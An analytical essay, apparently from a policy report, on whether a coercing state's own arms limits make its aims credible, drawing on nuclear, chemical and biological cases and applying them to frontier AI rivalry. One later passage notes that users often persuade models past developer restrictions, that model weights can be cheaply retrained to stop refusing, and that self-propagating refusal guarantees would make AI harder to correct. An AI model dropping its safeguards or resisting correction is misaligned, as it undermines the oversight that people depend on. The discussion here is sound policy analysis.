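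Later scholarship also gives the monopoly charge some support. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their dominance, and that both feared these challenges could make war between them more likely. If this is right, the desire for stability was hard to separate from the desire to stay dominant even in Washington, and Beijing could hardly have been expected to tell them apart.

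On July 31, 1963, China made a counteroffer, proposing that every country renounce and destroy its nuclear weapons (Peking Review, 1963). China had no such weapons, so it would have had to give up only its plans to build them. When it tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964, it said that it would not have needed one if the other countries had accepted its proposal (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1964).

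A fairer test ban in 1963 might not have persuaded Mao to give up China's nuclear program, which he had authorized in January 1955 during a confrontation with the United States near Taiwan. But the treaty did affect how China described American motives, because the United States proposed to stop testing after it had already learned most of what it needed from tests. B would view a ceiling on AI training similarly if it spared A's existing models.

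More than a hundred other governments signed the treaty within months. Pakistan was among them, but its ambassador told Chen that his government would also call for an end to underground tests. The modest limit on the nuclear powers therefore won wide support, but it did not change China's conduct or ease its suspicion.

### Iraq's disarmament and a promise to its region

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687 in April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. The resolution required Iraq to give up chemical and biological weapons, material for nuclear weapons, and missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers. In paragraph 14, the Council described these actions as "steps towards the goal" of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that deliver them.

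Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it owned. Inspectors would then destroy or remove it, and sanctions would continue until the Council was satisfied. Paragraph 14 had no timetable, named no other country and gave the inspectors no authority outside Iraq. It required nothing of the United States, whose arsenal lay outside the region. If the zone had been created, Israel would probably have given up the most, since it was the only nuclear-armed state there.

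Iraq lost its weapons, but the Middle East never became a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. When the NPT's members made the treaty permanent in 1995, they passed a resolution in favor of such a zone, but Shaw notes that Egypt did not get what it had demanded. In 2010 they agreed to hold a conference on the zone in 2012. In November 2012, the United States announced that the conference would not take place. At the 2015 NPT review conference, the United States blocked a final document over another proposal to convene a conference on the zone. The UN has hosted yearly talks since 2019, but Israel has not taken part.

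Iraqi officials often cited paragraph 14 of Resolution 687, but it probably influenced them less than Saddam Hussein's belief that the sanctions would never end. In 2003 the United States and Britain cited the resolution as part of their justification for invading. They treated its demands on Iraq as still enforceable after twelve years, although nobody had ever tried to enforce the regional goal in paragraph 14.

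The unkept promise did more damage in Egypt. Egyptian governments have long refused the Additional Protocol, which gives international nuclear inspectors wider access, and say they will not accept more obligations while Israel remains outside the NPT. Egypt was never the target of Resolution 687, but its refusal has weakened inspections across the region.

### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military leadership on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90% typical of bombs. The board of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, had just found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. American intelligence agencies had said that spring they did not believe Iran was building a weapon.

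On the day of the American strikes, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared limited aims, saying the mission was not about regime change. Later that day, Trump asked online why there should not be a regime change. He had demanded Iran's unconditional surrender five days earlier. On June 26, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that the complaints about enrichment and missiles were pretexts and that the Americans wanted Iran to surrender.

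The two countries attacked again on February 28, 2026, and killed Khamenei at the start of a much larger war. Trump urged Iranians to wait until the bombing was finished and then take over their government. Both attacks came during talks between American and Iranian diplomats. Any Iranian official who had believed in June that the United States cared only about enrichment would have had trouble defending that view in March.

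Iran had other reasons for distrust, including the United States' withdrawal in 2018 from the agreement that limited Iran's enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (Miller, 2024) lists that withdrawal, the invasion of Iraq and the overthrow of Qaddafi among the reasons governments may doubt American promises in such bargains.

Israel has never joined the NPT or admitted to having nuclear weapons, but outside experts estimate it has about 90 warheads. At the 2026 review conference, Iran and some other states stressed that two nuclear-armed countries had attacked the inspected facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. That is a strong argument to make to governments that accepted the same bargain as Iran. In his message to Iranians, Khamenei accused the United States of wanting surrender, which he could have done even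 if it had been close to abolishing its arsenal.

The attackers used conventional bombs and missiles, so they could still have attacked Iran after giving up their nuclear weapons. Disarmament would have removed the double standard and a threat that might deter Iran from escalating. It might also have weakened one argument for an Iranian bomb. Iranian hard-liners could argue that North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 and the United States has not attacked its nuclear sites since. These changes might have mattered to Iran, but they would not have relieved its fear of being attacked again whatever it gave up.

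The strikes destroyed a great deal of equipment, but they also made Iran's program harder to monitor, and the attackers knew less about its uranium than before. Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors left in early July 2025. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack, a charge that recalls the espionage by inspectors in Iraq. A September agreement to resume inspections collapsed after Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions. Inspectors visited some undamaged sites, but by the start of the 2026 war they had not returned to the bombed enrichment plants or accounted for the 440 kilograms of uranium.

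Other governments disagreed about whom to blame. Flatoff and Kimball report that many, including Western ones, wanted the review conference to express concern about Iran's breach, while others saw the fighting as a reason to make progress on a regional zone. The coercers' arsenals can explain only part of this split, because governments were also reacting to the bombing, Iran's record and their ties with each side.

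### Does disarmament change what targets do?

The linkage hypothesis in political science holds that disarmament by nuclear powers helps to prevent proliferation. *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (Knopf 2012) sorts the arguments for and against it. The link would be direct if a nuclear power's weapons drove another country to build its own. Indian elites often cite China's bomb as a reason for India's. The link would be indirect if broken promises to disarm made third countries less willing to enforce nonproliferation rules. Some critics expect American cuts to have the opposite effect, by frightening allies into building their own nuclear weapons.

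Knopf concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament will tend to strengthen support for nonproliferation. In a short version of the article, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, he calls the likely effect modest. He compared the logic of the arguments rather than measuring the effect. He reasons that if regional rivalries or domestic politics explain some decisions but not all, disarmament probably matters in at least a few cases. That is plausible, but the number of cases could be very small.

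In *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, Kroenig (2016) compared the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 with whether other countries explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, and found no evidence of a relationship. He also found no evidence that arsenal size was related to the supply of sensitive nuclear technology to countries without the bomb, or to votes on nonproliferation in the Security Council. The results held when he measured American weapons in other ways.

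This is the best evidence against the linkage hypothesis about the target's behavior, but it has limits. Only nine countries other than the United States built a bomb in those years, so a modest effect on acquisition would be hard to detect. In any given year, the size of the American arsenal is also the same for every country in the data, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes over time, such as the end of the Cold War.

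A larger difficulty is that the United States never came close to disarming. Its stockpile fell from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 5,000 in 2011, but either stockpile could have destroyed any country it was pressing to give up the bomb, so those countries had little reason to feel safer. The cuts also left its power to dominate intact, which made them a weak signal of limited aims. Kroenig's finding therefore applies to partial cuts by a state that stays overwhelmingly strong, which is also what many proposals for a matching limit on AI would produce.

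Knopf objects to measuring disarmament by the number of warheads, because governments without nuclear weapons pay more attention to whether the nuclear powers plan to keep theirs forever. They judge this from policies such as ratifying the test ban. But the hypothesis may fail even with a different measure. Miller reviews statistical studies and country histories, and finds that American policy on arms control and disarmament was not a major factor in whether key countries committed to nonproliferation.

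Gibbons attributes those commitments mainly to American effort. In the cases Shaw summarizes, American diplomats tried to bring countries into the treaty through visits, offers of nuclear assistance and threats, and had most success with countries already closely tied to the American-led order. Japan and Indonesia eventually accepted the Additional Protocol, but Egypt did not. Scheinman (2021) likewise attributes the small number of nuclear-armed states to many causes, including cooperation among the major powers, American security guarantees, and the treaty and its norms.

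None of these studies measures what targets believed. For example, they could record only that Cuba complied. Evidence about beliefs comes from records such as Chen's conversation with the ambassador and Pauly's recordings of Saddam. These records show leaders worrying about monopoly, endless sanctions and attack, but not how they would have reacted to a coercer that disarmed, because no nuclear power has tried it.

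### Does it win over third parties?

There is a stronger case that disarmament influences governments other than the ones being pressured. Reif reports that in 2009 a bipartisan commission appointed by the US Congress doubted that American nuclear cuts would have any good effect on countries like Iran and North Korea. But the commission warned that other nations might withhold support for nonproliferation if the nuclear powers took no further agreed steps to rely less on their weapons.

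Knopf gives a psychological reason why governments without nuclear weapons may resist tougher inspections when the nuclear powers haven't kept their side of the bargain, even though these governments don't want a neighbor to get the bomb. People who think someone has cheated them often refuse to cooperate, even when refusing hurts them. In its 2008 defense strategy, Brazil openly refused to add to its NPT obligations until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament.

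Kaplow (2014) adds some statistical support. He argues that where states need reciprocity from one another, an institution's record of compliance should affect whether members comply later, and he found strong evidence for this in data on violations of the nonproliferation rules. His results suggest that governments notice whether others keep their promises, but members may be more or less forgiving of slow progress on Article VI than of such violations.

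Resentment has also had milder effects than the warnings suggest. In 2017, frustrated governments wrote a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The governments that wrote it did not leave the NPT in protest, and Miller expects that any country that left would face serious consequences. Ordinary people may find the double standard less offensive than diplomats do. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, a 2023 survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries, found that publics around the world support keeping nuclear arsenals for deterrence and also want to eliminate them.

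Even a small loss of support could matter to a coercer that needs many partners. Suppose ten countries could each sell B the equipment to rebuild its data center, and A needs all ten to refuse. If each has an independent 95% chance of refusing, all ten will refuse about 60% of the time. If resentment at A's own AI program lowers each country's chance to 90%, that falls to about 35%. A researcher who studied any one supplier would see a drop of five percentage points and might reasonably call it modest.

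## What happened when the coercer gave up the same chemical or biological weapons?

The United States has kept its nuclear weapons, but it has given up its biological and chemical ones. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and George H.W. Bush promised in 1991 to destroy every American chemical weapon. The United States later pressed Moscow to close a secret biological program and threatened to bomb Syria over chemical weapons. These are the closest historical cases to a matching limit, because the limit for both sides was zero.

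### How the United States gave up chemical weapons

In the late 1980s the United States was still making nerve gas shells, and it reserved the right to use chemical weapons if an enemy used them first. In June 1990 President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to end production, cut their stocks by about 80% and let each other's inspectors watch the destruction. They hoped this would discourage smaller countries from acquiring such weapons, according to *Superpowers to destroy chemical weapons*, a History.com article.

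Washington was also negotiating a worldwide ban, but it wanted to keep 2% of its stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined. Other governments objected that this would create two classes of members, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty had. Bush dropped the demand on May 13, 1991, six weeks after the Security Council had ordered Iraq to disarm. In a statement reproduced by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991), he promised that once the ban took effect, the United States would never use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, and would destroy all its stocks within ten years. He also proposed that members refuse to trade in weapons-related chemicals with countries that stayed out. The Heritage Foundation's *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms* argued that Bush should withdraw his offer and keep a small arsenal,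 because only a threat to retaliate would deter an attack.

Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention sixteen months after Bush's announcement, and about 130 countries signed it within days after it opened for signature in January 1993. The Gulf War and the end of the Cold War had made a ban easier, so Bush's concession only partly explains the agreement.

The pledge did less to persuade the countries Bush most wanted to disarm. Later in May 1991 he built on it by proposing arms control for the Middle East, and he asked every state in the region to become an original party to the convention, according to the text published by The American Presidency Project. Israel signed but never ratified. Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria refused to sign, and several Arab governments said they would not renounce chemical weapons while Israel had nuclear ones. Bush could not meet that objection by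 giving up American nerve gas. B might object in the same way if it wanted advanced AI to offset A's navy, because a limit on A's AI would not address B's main worry.

The convention came into force in 1997, so Bush's ten years ran out in 2007. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2023), the convention's inspectorate, confirmed that the United States destroyed its last declared munition at a plant in Kentucky on July 7, 2023. The U.S. Department of War's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations* says this met the U.S. commitment to finish by September 30, 2023, about 16 years later than Bush had promised.

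### Why did Syria give in?

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed many hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States blamed Bashar al-Assad's government and prepared to bomb Syria. On September 9, John Kerry, the American secretary of state, remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons. Russia turned the remark into a proposal the same day. By September 14, Syria had applied to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Kerry and his Russian counterpart had agreed on a plan to remove or destroy the whole stockpile by the middle of 2014.

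The United States had destroyed about 90% of its own stockpile by then, but it still had about 2,800 metric tons of chemical agent, while Syria declared about 1,300. Washington was demanding that Syria eliminate its stockpile in nine months, during a civil war, although the United States had not finished destroying its own after sixteen years.

The threat of force is the obvious explanation for Syria's decision, because Assad had refused to join the convention for years and changed his mind within days of the threat. But the threat was losing credibility. The British Parliament had voted against taking part, and the US Congress looked likely to refuse its approval. Assad told Russian television that he was acting because of Russia and not because of American threats, though he had reason to say this whether or not it was true. He said Syria would follow through only if the United States stopped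 threatening it and stopped arming the rebels, and that Israel should be the first in the region to honor such agreements. He wanted an assurance that he would not be attacked, and did not make his compliance depend on when the plant in Kentucky would finish its work.

Russia had its own reasons to cooperate, since the plan saved an ally from being bombed and kept nerve gas away from jihadist rebels. The convention also made the plan easier for Russia to support, because Syria could join a treaty with 189 members instead of surrendering to an American demand. Russia had accepted the same limit and was also late in meeting it. On September 27 the Security Council endorsed the plan unanimously, after Russia and China had vetoed three earlier resolutions on Syria.

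Other governments noticed that the United States was late. When the OPCW won the Nobel Peace Prize that October, the Nobel committee complained that some countries, especially the United States and Russia, had missed the 2012 deadline for destroying their weapons. But the delay didn't keep anyone from supporting the plan. Other governments could see that destruction was under way because OPCW inspectors were monitoring it.

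American disarmament therefore probably had little effect on Assad's decision but helped to turn it into a plan that Russia and others could support. The US Army had also learned to neutralize chemical agents while destroying its own, and it used similar equipment aboard a ship in the Mediterranean to destroy about 600 tons of Syria's most dangerous chemicals.

### What Syria kept

Assad handed over the last of his declared chemicals in June 2014, but the declaration was false. From 2014 on, the OPCW could not confirm that it was complete, and international investigators later found that his forces had used sarin again in 2017. Inspectors did not prove that he had hidden weapons until after rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

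Syria's new government has arranged 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May 2026, an OPCW team found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta. France's delegate told the Security Council that the discovery was only beginning to reveal what Syria had hidden. Syria has since destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

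The threat of force got Syria to surrender a large arsenal, but not all of it. Assad may have kept the rest because he doubted the United States would leave him alone, or because he wanted to use it against rebels. His later use of sarin makes the second reason more likely, and American restraint would not have removed that motive.

### Nixon's renunciation

According to Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons and limit itself to defensive research, such as work on vaccines. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. Over the next few years, the United States destroyed its stocks and turned over most of the buildings at Fort Detrick, the program's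 center in Maryland, to cancer research.

Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Britain's draft had included a ban on research and a means of investigating violations, but the two superpowers removed the research ban and included no system of inspections. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

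The Soviet Union had already decided to expand its program. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. The expanded program used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier or harder to treat, and it ran for about twenty years behind a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The program employed tens of thousands of people at its peak.

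Nixon was not coercing the Soviet Union over biological weapons in 1969, so the case can't show whether restraint makes a threat work better. But it tests whether a state that has given up a weapon can convince its rival that it has.

### Who in Moscow believed it?

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who defected to the United States in 1992, writes in his memoir *Biohazard*, "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement." He and his colleagues thought the Americans were only hiding their work better. They noticed that a small army medical unit had started work at Fort Detrick, officially to develop defenses, and that it seemed to grow every year. If A accepted a limit on frontier AI but kept a laboratory for safety research, B might be just as suspicious of the laboratory.

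Alibek was a teenager in 1969 and joined the program only in the mid-1970s, so he can't say firsthand what officials thought when Nixon spoke. The Los Angeles Times (2007) also questioned his reliability, noting that in 2003 he had said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. But other former Soviet scientists support him on this point. All the scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had heard at KGB briefings that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same.

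The Americans offered some evidence in August 1972, when they let a small delegation led by the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, tour former weapons facilities, but he complained that the visit was superficial. A guided tour could not have proved that the work had stopped, because Soviet officials could accept that the old laboratories had closed and still say that the work had moved to universities and private companies.

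American intelligence had also made the truth harder to believe. In the 1960s the Army and the FBI used double agents to mislead Moscow about American biological weapons, and after Nixon's announcement the agents falsely reported that the program was continuing. Officials eventually realized this was a bad idea and stopped, but *Mysteries of the Soviet biological weapons program* (2012) points out that they had no good way to take the story back. Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggest that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax production, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The evidence for this is thin, since the Politburo documents now available don't mention the false reports. Still, A's spies might be similarly tempted to exaggerate the strength of A's secret AI while its diplomats want B to believe that A has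 stopped.

The most powerful Soviet officials may not have been deceived. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have seen raw reports showing that the United States had ended its program. Alibek came to suspect the same, and concluded that the leadership needed the story of an American program to give Soviet scientists a sense of urgency.

Zilinskas finds several reasons for the expansion that did not depend on fear of an American program. Leading biologists wanted money for genetics and knew that the military was the best place to get it. The General Staff liked the idea of a weapon its enemies didn't know about and could not defend against, and it expected to keep the program secret. Officials who thought this way would have found the program more attractive if they had believed Nixon, because the Soviet Union would then have had such weapons to itself. A faces the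 same problem if it limits its own AI, because B has more to gain from a secret project if it is sure that A has stopped.

Unverified American restraint therefore did not reassure the Soviet scientists who did the work, and it could not have stopped Soviet leaders who saw an opportunity. Inspections in the United States might have helped reassure the scientists, but stopping the leaders would have required inspectors in the Soviet Union.

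### What happened when they could check

A senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989 and described the program. The American and British governments then privately pressed Gorbachev to end it. Their experts visited Soviet sites in January 1991, and in December a Soviet team that included Alibek inspected four American sites in return.

Before the Soviet inspectors left, the head of Biopreparat, Yury Kalinin, reportedly told one of them to come back with evidence that the Americans were making weapons. At Fort Detrick they asked to see a suspicious round building and found a pile of gray powder inside, which a colonel tasted and identified as road salt. One inspector climbed onto a laboratory bench and started removing ceiling tiles. Alibek learned at Fort Detrick that the Americans had two anthrax specialists, compared with two thousand on the Soviet side. At a former weapons plant in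 Arkansas, another inspector climbed a water tower to check what it was, and Alibek found dusty, disused tanks and a notebook dated 1973.

By the end of the trip Alibek was convinced that the United States had no biological weapons program, but the military members of the team were not. In a summary they attached to the team's report, Kalinin and a colleague claimed the visit had proved that the program existed. The military recommended that Russia continue its research, but Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, banned offensive work in April 1992.

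Reciprocal inspections can persuade people who want the truth, but officials can also use them to obstruct. In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to further visits. Russian negotiators then insisted on settling detailed rules before anyone could enter military sites, and demanded access to American military laboratories overseas. The process had collapsed by 1996. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that Russia's main military biological institutes were still closed to outsiders.

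| | Syria, 2013 | Soviet biological program |
|---|---|---|
| American restraint | About 90% complete | Complete by the early 1970s |
| Could the target check it? | Yes, through international inspectors | Barely, until 1991 |
| Pressure on the target | Threat of bombing | Almost none until 1990 |
| What the target did | Gave up about 1,300 tons and hid the rest | Secretly expanded |

The target gave up more in the case where American restraint was less complete. Two cases can't prove much, especially because one target was a superpower and the other was fighting for survival. But they suggest that threats and inspections matter more than how thoroughly the coercer has disarmed.

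### Weapons that were easy to give up

Frontier AI would be much harder for a coercer to renounce than biological weapons were. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had argued for ending the biological program, explained in PBS's *Plague War* that he and his colleagues had not thought the weapons ineffective, but feared that American research would show other countries how to "destroy whole countries". The United States could already do that with nuclear weapons, so Nixon gave up weapons the country didn't need and made it less likely that weaker states would get them.

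Chemical weapons had also lost much of their value. Andrian Danilevich, a Soviet general whom Zilinskas quotes, said they became a secondary means of fighting once nuclear weapons existed, but that the Soviet Union still could not let the United States get ahead in them. Even a weapon of little use can therefore be hard to give up while a rival has it.

A state seeking dominance could have sincerely made both American renunciations, since it would have kept its nuclear arsenal and conventional forces intact. It would not have needed to cheat, so in the earlier example even perfect inspections would have left a target's estimate of its aims at 50%. The target would have learned only that it was safe from those particular weapons.

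With frontier AI, A would be limiting the technology that might give it dominance. If B could verify that A kept to the limit, A's acceptance would be better evidence of limited aims than anything Nixon or Bush did, but A would also have much more reason to refuse. The naval powers at Washington in 1922 came closer to this sacrifice because battleships were the most prized weapons at sea, though each country agreed only to have fewer of them.

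A would also lose much more outside its armed forces. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals only when someone intends them as weapons, so American companies could go on making pesticides and plastics, and their trade association supported the treaty. The biological convention likewise left drug companies free to work on dangerous germs for medicine. A limit on frontier AI would be harder to confine to military uses, because a company may sell the same model to hospitals and to the air force, and a cap on training would deprive both of a better model.

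## Can limited aims be made believable in other ways?

A limit on frontier AI would deprive A of so much outside its armed forces that A has good reason to look for a less burdensome way to convince B that its aims are limited. The United States and Britain gave up none of their nuclear weapons in their bargain with Libya, but a substitute for a matching limit on AI has to relieve B's fear of domination while A keeps developing frontier AI.

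### A gentler way to coerce

A could have attacked less destructively. Its hackers might have encrypted the files from B's training run, admitted it and offered to hand over the key once B agreed to terms. B would have lost time but no chips, and if A had left the banking and email servers in the same building alone, B could have seen that A objected to one particular project. But a state seeking dominance may need only to delay its rival. If A were four months from a decisive lead, locking B's files for four months would help it as much as bombing the building.

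A could also publish a condition for ending its attacks, such as human review of every change that B's AI systems propose to their successors. This would relieve B's fear of endless new demands, provided that A did not judge B's compliance itself, as the Allies had judged Germany's. Even with a fair judge, A would keep advancing while B complied.

An offer to share the benefits of A's AI would give B some reason to welcome A's progress. A could promise cheap access to its models, or to the medicines they help to discover. But if B used the models over the internet, A could cut it off at any time, so B would become more dependent on A as it grew richer. If A handed over the models themselves, B would have the kind of AI that A had attacked it for trying to build.

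Sharing control would go further. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes a RAND paper on seven possible American strategies for superintelligence. In one, "Co-Development", the United States would lead a consortium that included China, with pooled compute, shared governance and monitoring. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, governments make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

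These arrangements could still reassure B while A advanced, because B would advance too. But in the consortium A would no longer have its own program, and by publishing its research A would lose whatever part of its lead came from better methods, though it would keep its chips. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China but is only a few months ahead in research. A coercer that feared losing control of AI would also hesitate to publish its methods, which may be why *AI 2040* combines openness with a long delay.

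### Keeping the power but promising not to use it

A matching limit would keep A from gaining a decisive advantage, whereas the measures Patell and Guest propose would keep A from using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival.

Some of these measures would guarantee that A's AI systems lack a particular ability, such as the ability to design a weapon that would disarm a rival. Others would let the systems have the ability but guarantee that they would refuse to use it, even if ordered to.

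A system that could not design weapons would be safer for B but hard to build. Dangerous abilities may emerge as models become more capable in general, so A would have to find and remove them. Patell and Guest discuss devices on AI chips that might enforce such restrictions, but the devices could take several years to develop. Even an AI that could not design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons. To prevent that, A might have to give up much of the useful research too.

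Refusal would be easier to attempt. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the model specifications they train their systems to follow. The United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 statement with China. Companies write these specifications, but B would probably hold A's government responsible for them. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers linked Google DeepMind's abilities to American state power.

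A specification might stop an official from using an AI to plan a conquest, but users have often persuaded models to do things their developers had forbidden. Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can also cheaply train it to stop refusing requests. A's government could probably get the weights of its own companies' models.

The refusal would have to survive in later models. Patell and Guest consider AI systems that would help build a successor only if it had the same guarantee. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing the guarantee on intact, the guarantee would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten generations. Patell and Guest warn that such systems would also be harder to correct if their developers had made a mistake. A coercer that said it feared losing control of AI would have trouble defending that risk.

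A law could protect B from a leader who wanted to act alone. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say before a first strike, which they define as a preemptive attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Under current law, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of using force and stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. But the Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities" and so could continue past the deadline.

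If A's legislature had to approve a first strike in advance, a new leader who wanted dominance would still need its consent. Patell and Guest note that such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and end the same day. Exceptions for covert action can also keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely, and an attack on a rival's AI might well begin covertly. If A were China, such a law would do little to reassure B, because China's legislature does not act independently of its leaders.

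Patell and Guest would also tighten oversight of the Pentagon's most secret weapons programs. That could backfire, because a public rule about AI-designed weapons would suggest that A expected to have some.

### Penalties that don't depend on politics

A could instead put valuable property where breaking its word would mean losing it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if America attacked. Unlike a cash deposit, which a patient aggressor could recover before attacking, the chips could stay abroad indefinitely while American companies went on using them.

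In the earlier example, A has 10 units of hardware after its strike and B has 2. A would have to keep 5 of its units abroad for their loss to restore the earlier ratio of 2.5 to 1. Even then, the loss might come too late, because A could already have copied home any model it had trained on those chips. A might also take the chips back by force, though it would then have to attack the host and B at about the same time. The host would also have to protect the site from everyone else, and Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf show that this would not be easy.

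A could also build weapons that work only in defense. Patell and Guest call these "active shields", a term they take from the engineer Eric Drexler, who discussed such weapons in 1987. For example, a missile might stay locked until its sensors confirmed that an enemy had attacked. B would need to know that the lock was genuine, that A had few weapons without one, and that A could not open it by staging an attack on itself. B would also have a reason to fool the sensors, so that A's weapons stayed locked during a real attack.

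Nuclear weapons already have locks that stop an unauthorized officer from using them, but these locks don't stop a government. A lock based on location would be simpler than one that had to determine who started a war, since a missile would only need to disable itself on entering B's airspace. Locks would do little about cyberattacks, because A could always write new code without one.

A could also arrange to suffer an automatic penalty. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that would cut the power to A's military data centers if sensors detected a first strike. They compare this to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If any participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

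Britain, France and Germany used the Iran nuclear deal's snapback provision to restore UN sanctions in 2025, which shows that a nearly automatic penalty can work. But the penalty fell on Iran, the weaker side, and the United States faced none like it when it left the deal in 2018. A powerful coercer would be reluctant to make its own defenses subject to a similar penalty, because its rival might trigger it with fake evidence of an attack.

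Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept escrow, active shields or automatic penalties today. They don't expect any one of their more practical measures to be enough, so they suggest combining several. If three measures each had an independent 40% chance of stopping a bid for dominance, there would be a 78% chance that at least one would succeed. But a government set on dominance could plan to repeal the law, retrain the models and seize the chips together, so the true chance would probably be lower.

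### Making second place safe

B might care less about A's promises if falling behind were less dangerous. Two RAND proposals from 2026 aim to reduce that danger, though both are mainly advice to the United States.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. They would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that neither seemed to be trying to subjugate the other. The United States would gather better intelligence on Chinese AI and keep investing in its own AI. Above all, it would make its data centers, infrastructure and society more resilient to attacks and accidents.

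Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and at different speeds in different fields, so there would be no single moment when one country could impose its will on the other. He also thinks MAIM gets the logic of nuclear deterrence backward. In his view, the Cold War stayed peaceful because each superpower could retaliate after an attack, not because each kept threatening to attack first.

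A state that adopted this plan would give up preventive strikes, so it would have no coercion to justify. After its strike, A could still adopt part of the plan by promising not to attack B's AI program again. That would address B's fear of another attack, which a matching limit does little to relieve. Mazarr admits that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, but thinks other measures could build on those promises.

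B would find the rest of the plan harder to accept, because A would keep investing in AI while hiding, dispersing and hardening its data centers. B would have time to respond to each advance if AI progress is gradual, but if it is sudden, A could approach dominance at sites that B could no longer reach. METR's later estimate of the research speed-up at Anthropic makes it harder to assume that progress will be gradual, although faster research wouldn't necessarily produce a sudden military advantage.

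Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to "ride out" the transition to AGI however it unfolds, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. If B had similar protection, it would have less to fear from A's lead. In Patell and Guest's model, if better defenses cut B's loss from subjection from 50 to 10 while its loss from war stayed at 5, B could tolerate a 50% risk that A would turn aggressive, up from 10%, without changing its opinion of A.

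Second place may be survivable. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that existing political and military realities would make AGI less revolutionary than people might expect. In war, for example, opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose. A genius playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who chooses at random would win only a third of the time on average. But unpredictability would help B less if A's AI had also given A ten times as many drones.

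If A becomes more resilient and B doesn't, A has less to fear from retaliation and can attack more freely. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, finds that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into decisive competitive ones.

To reassure B this way, A would have to help B defend itself, perhaps by sharing software patches and warnings of attacks, and let B move its data centers to safer places. A state seeking dominance would be very reluctant to do that, so B could treat it as good evidence of limited aims. But these steps would also protect B's AI program from A's next strike, so A would give up much of its ability to enforce the demand it made by striking.

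### Could someone else do the coercing?

A might be easier to believe if it acted in a coalition, depending on the coalition's purpose. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay by the physicist Max Tegmark, criticizes a strategy that Dario Amodei and RAND call the "entente". Amodei describes a coalition of democracies that would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. According to Tegmark, other people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", and B would probably see it that way too.

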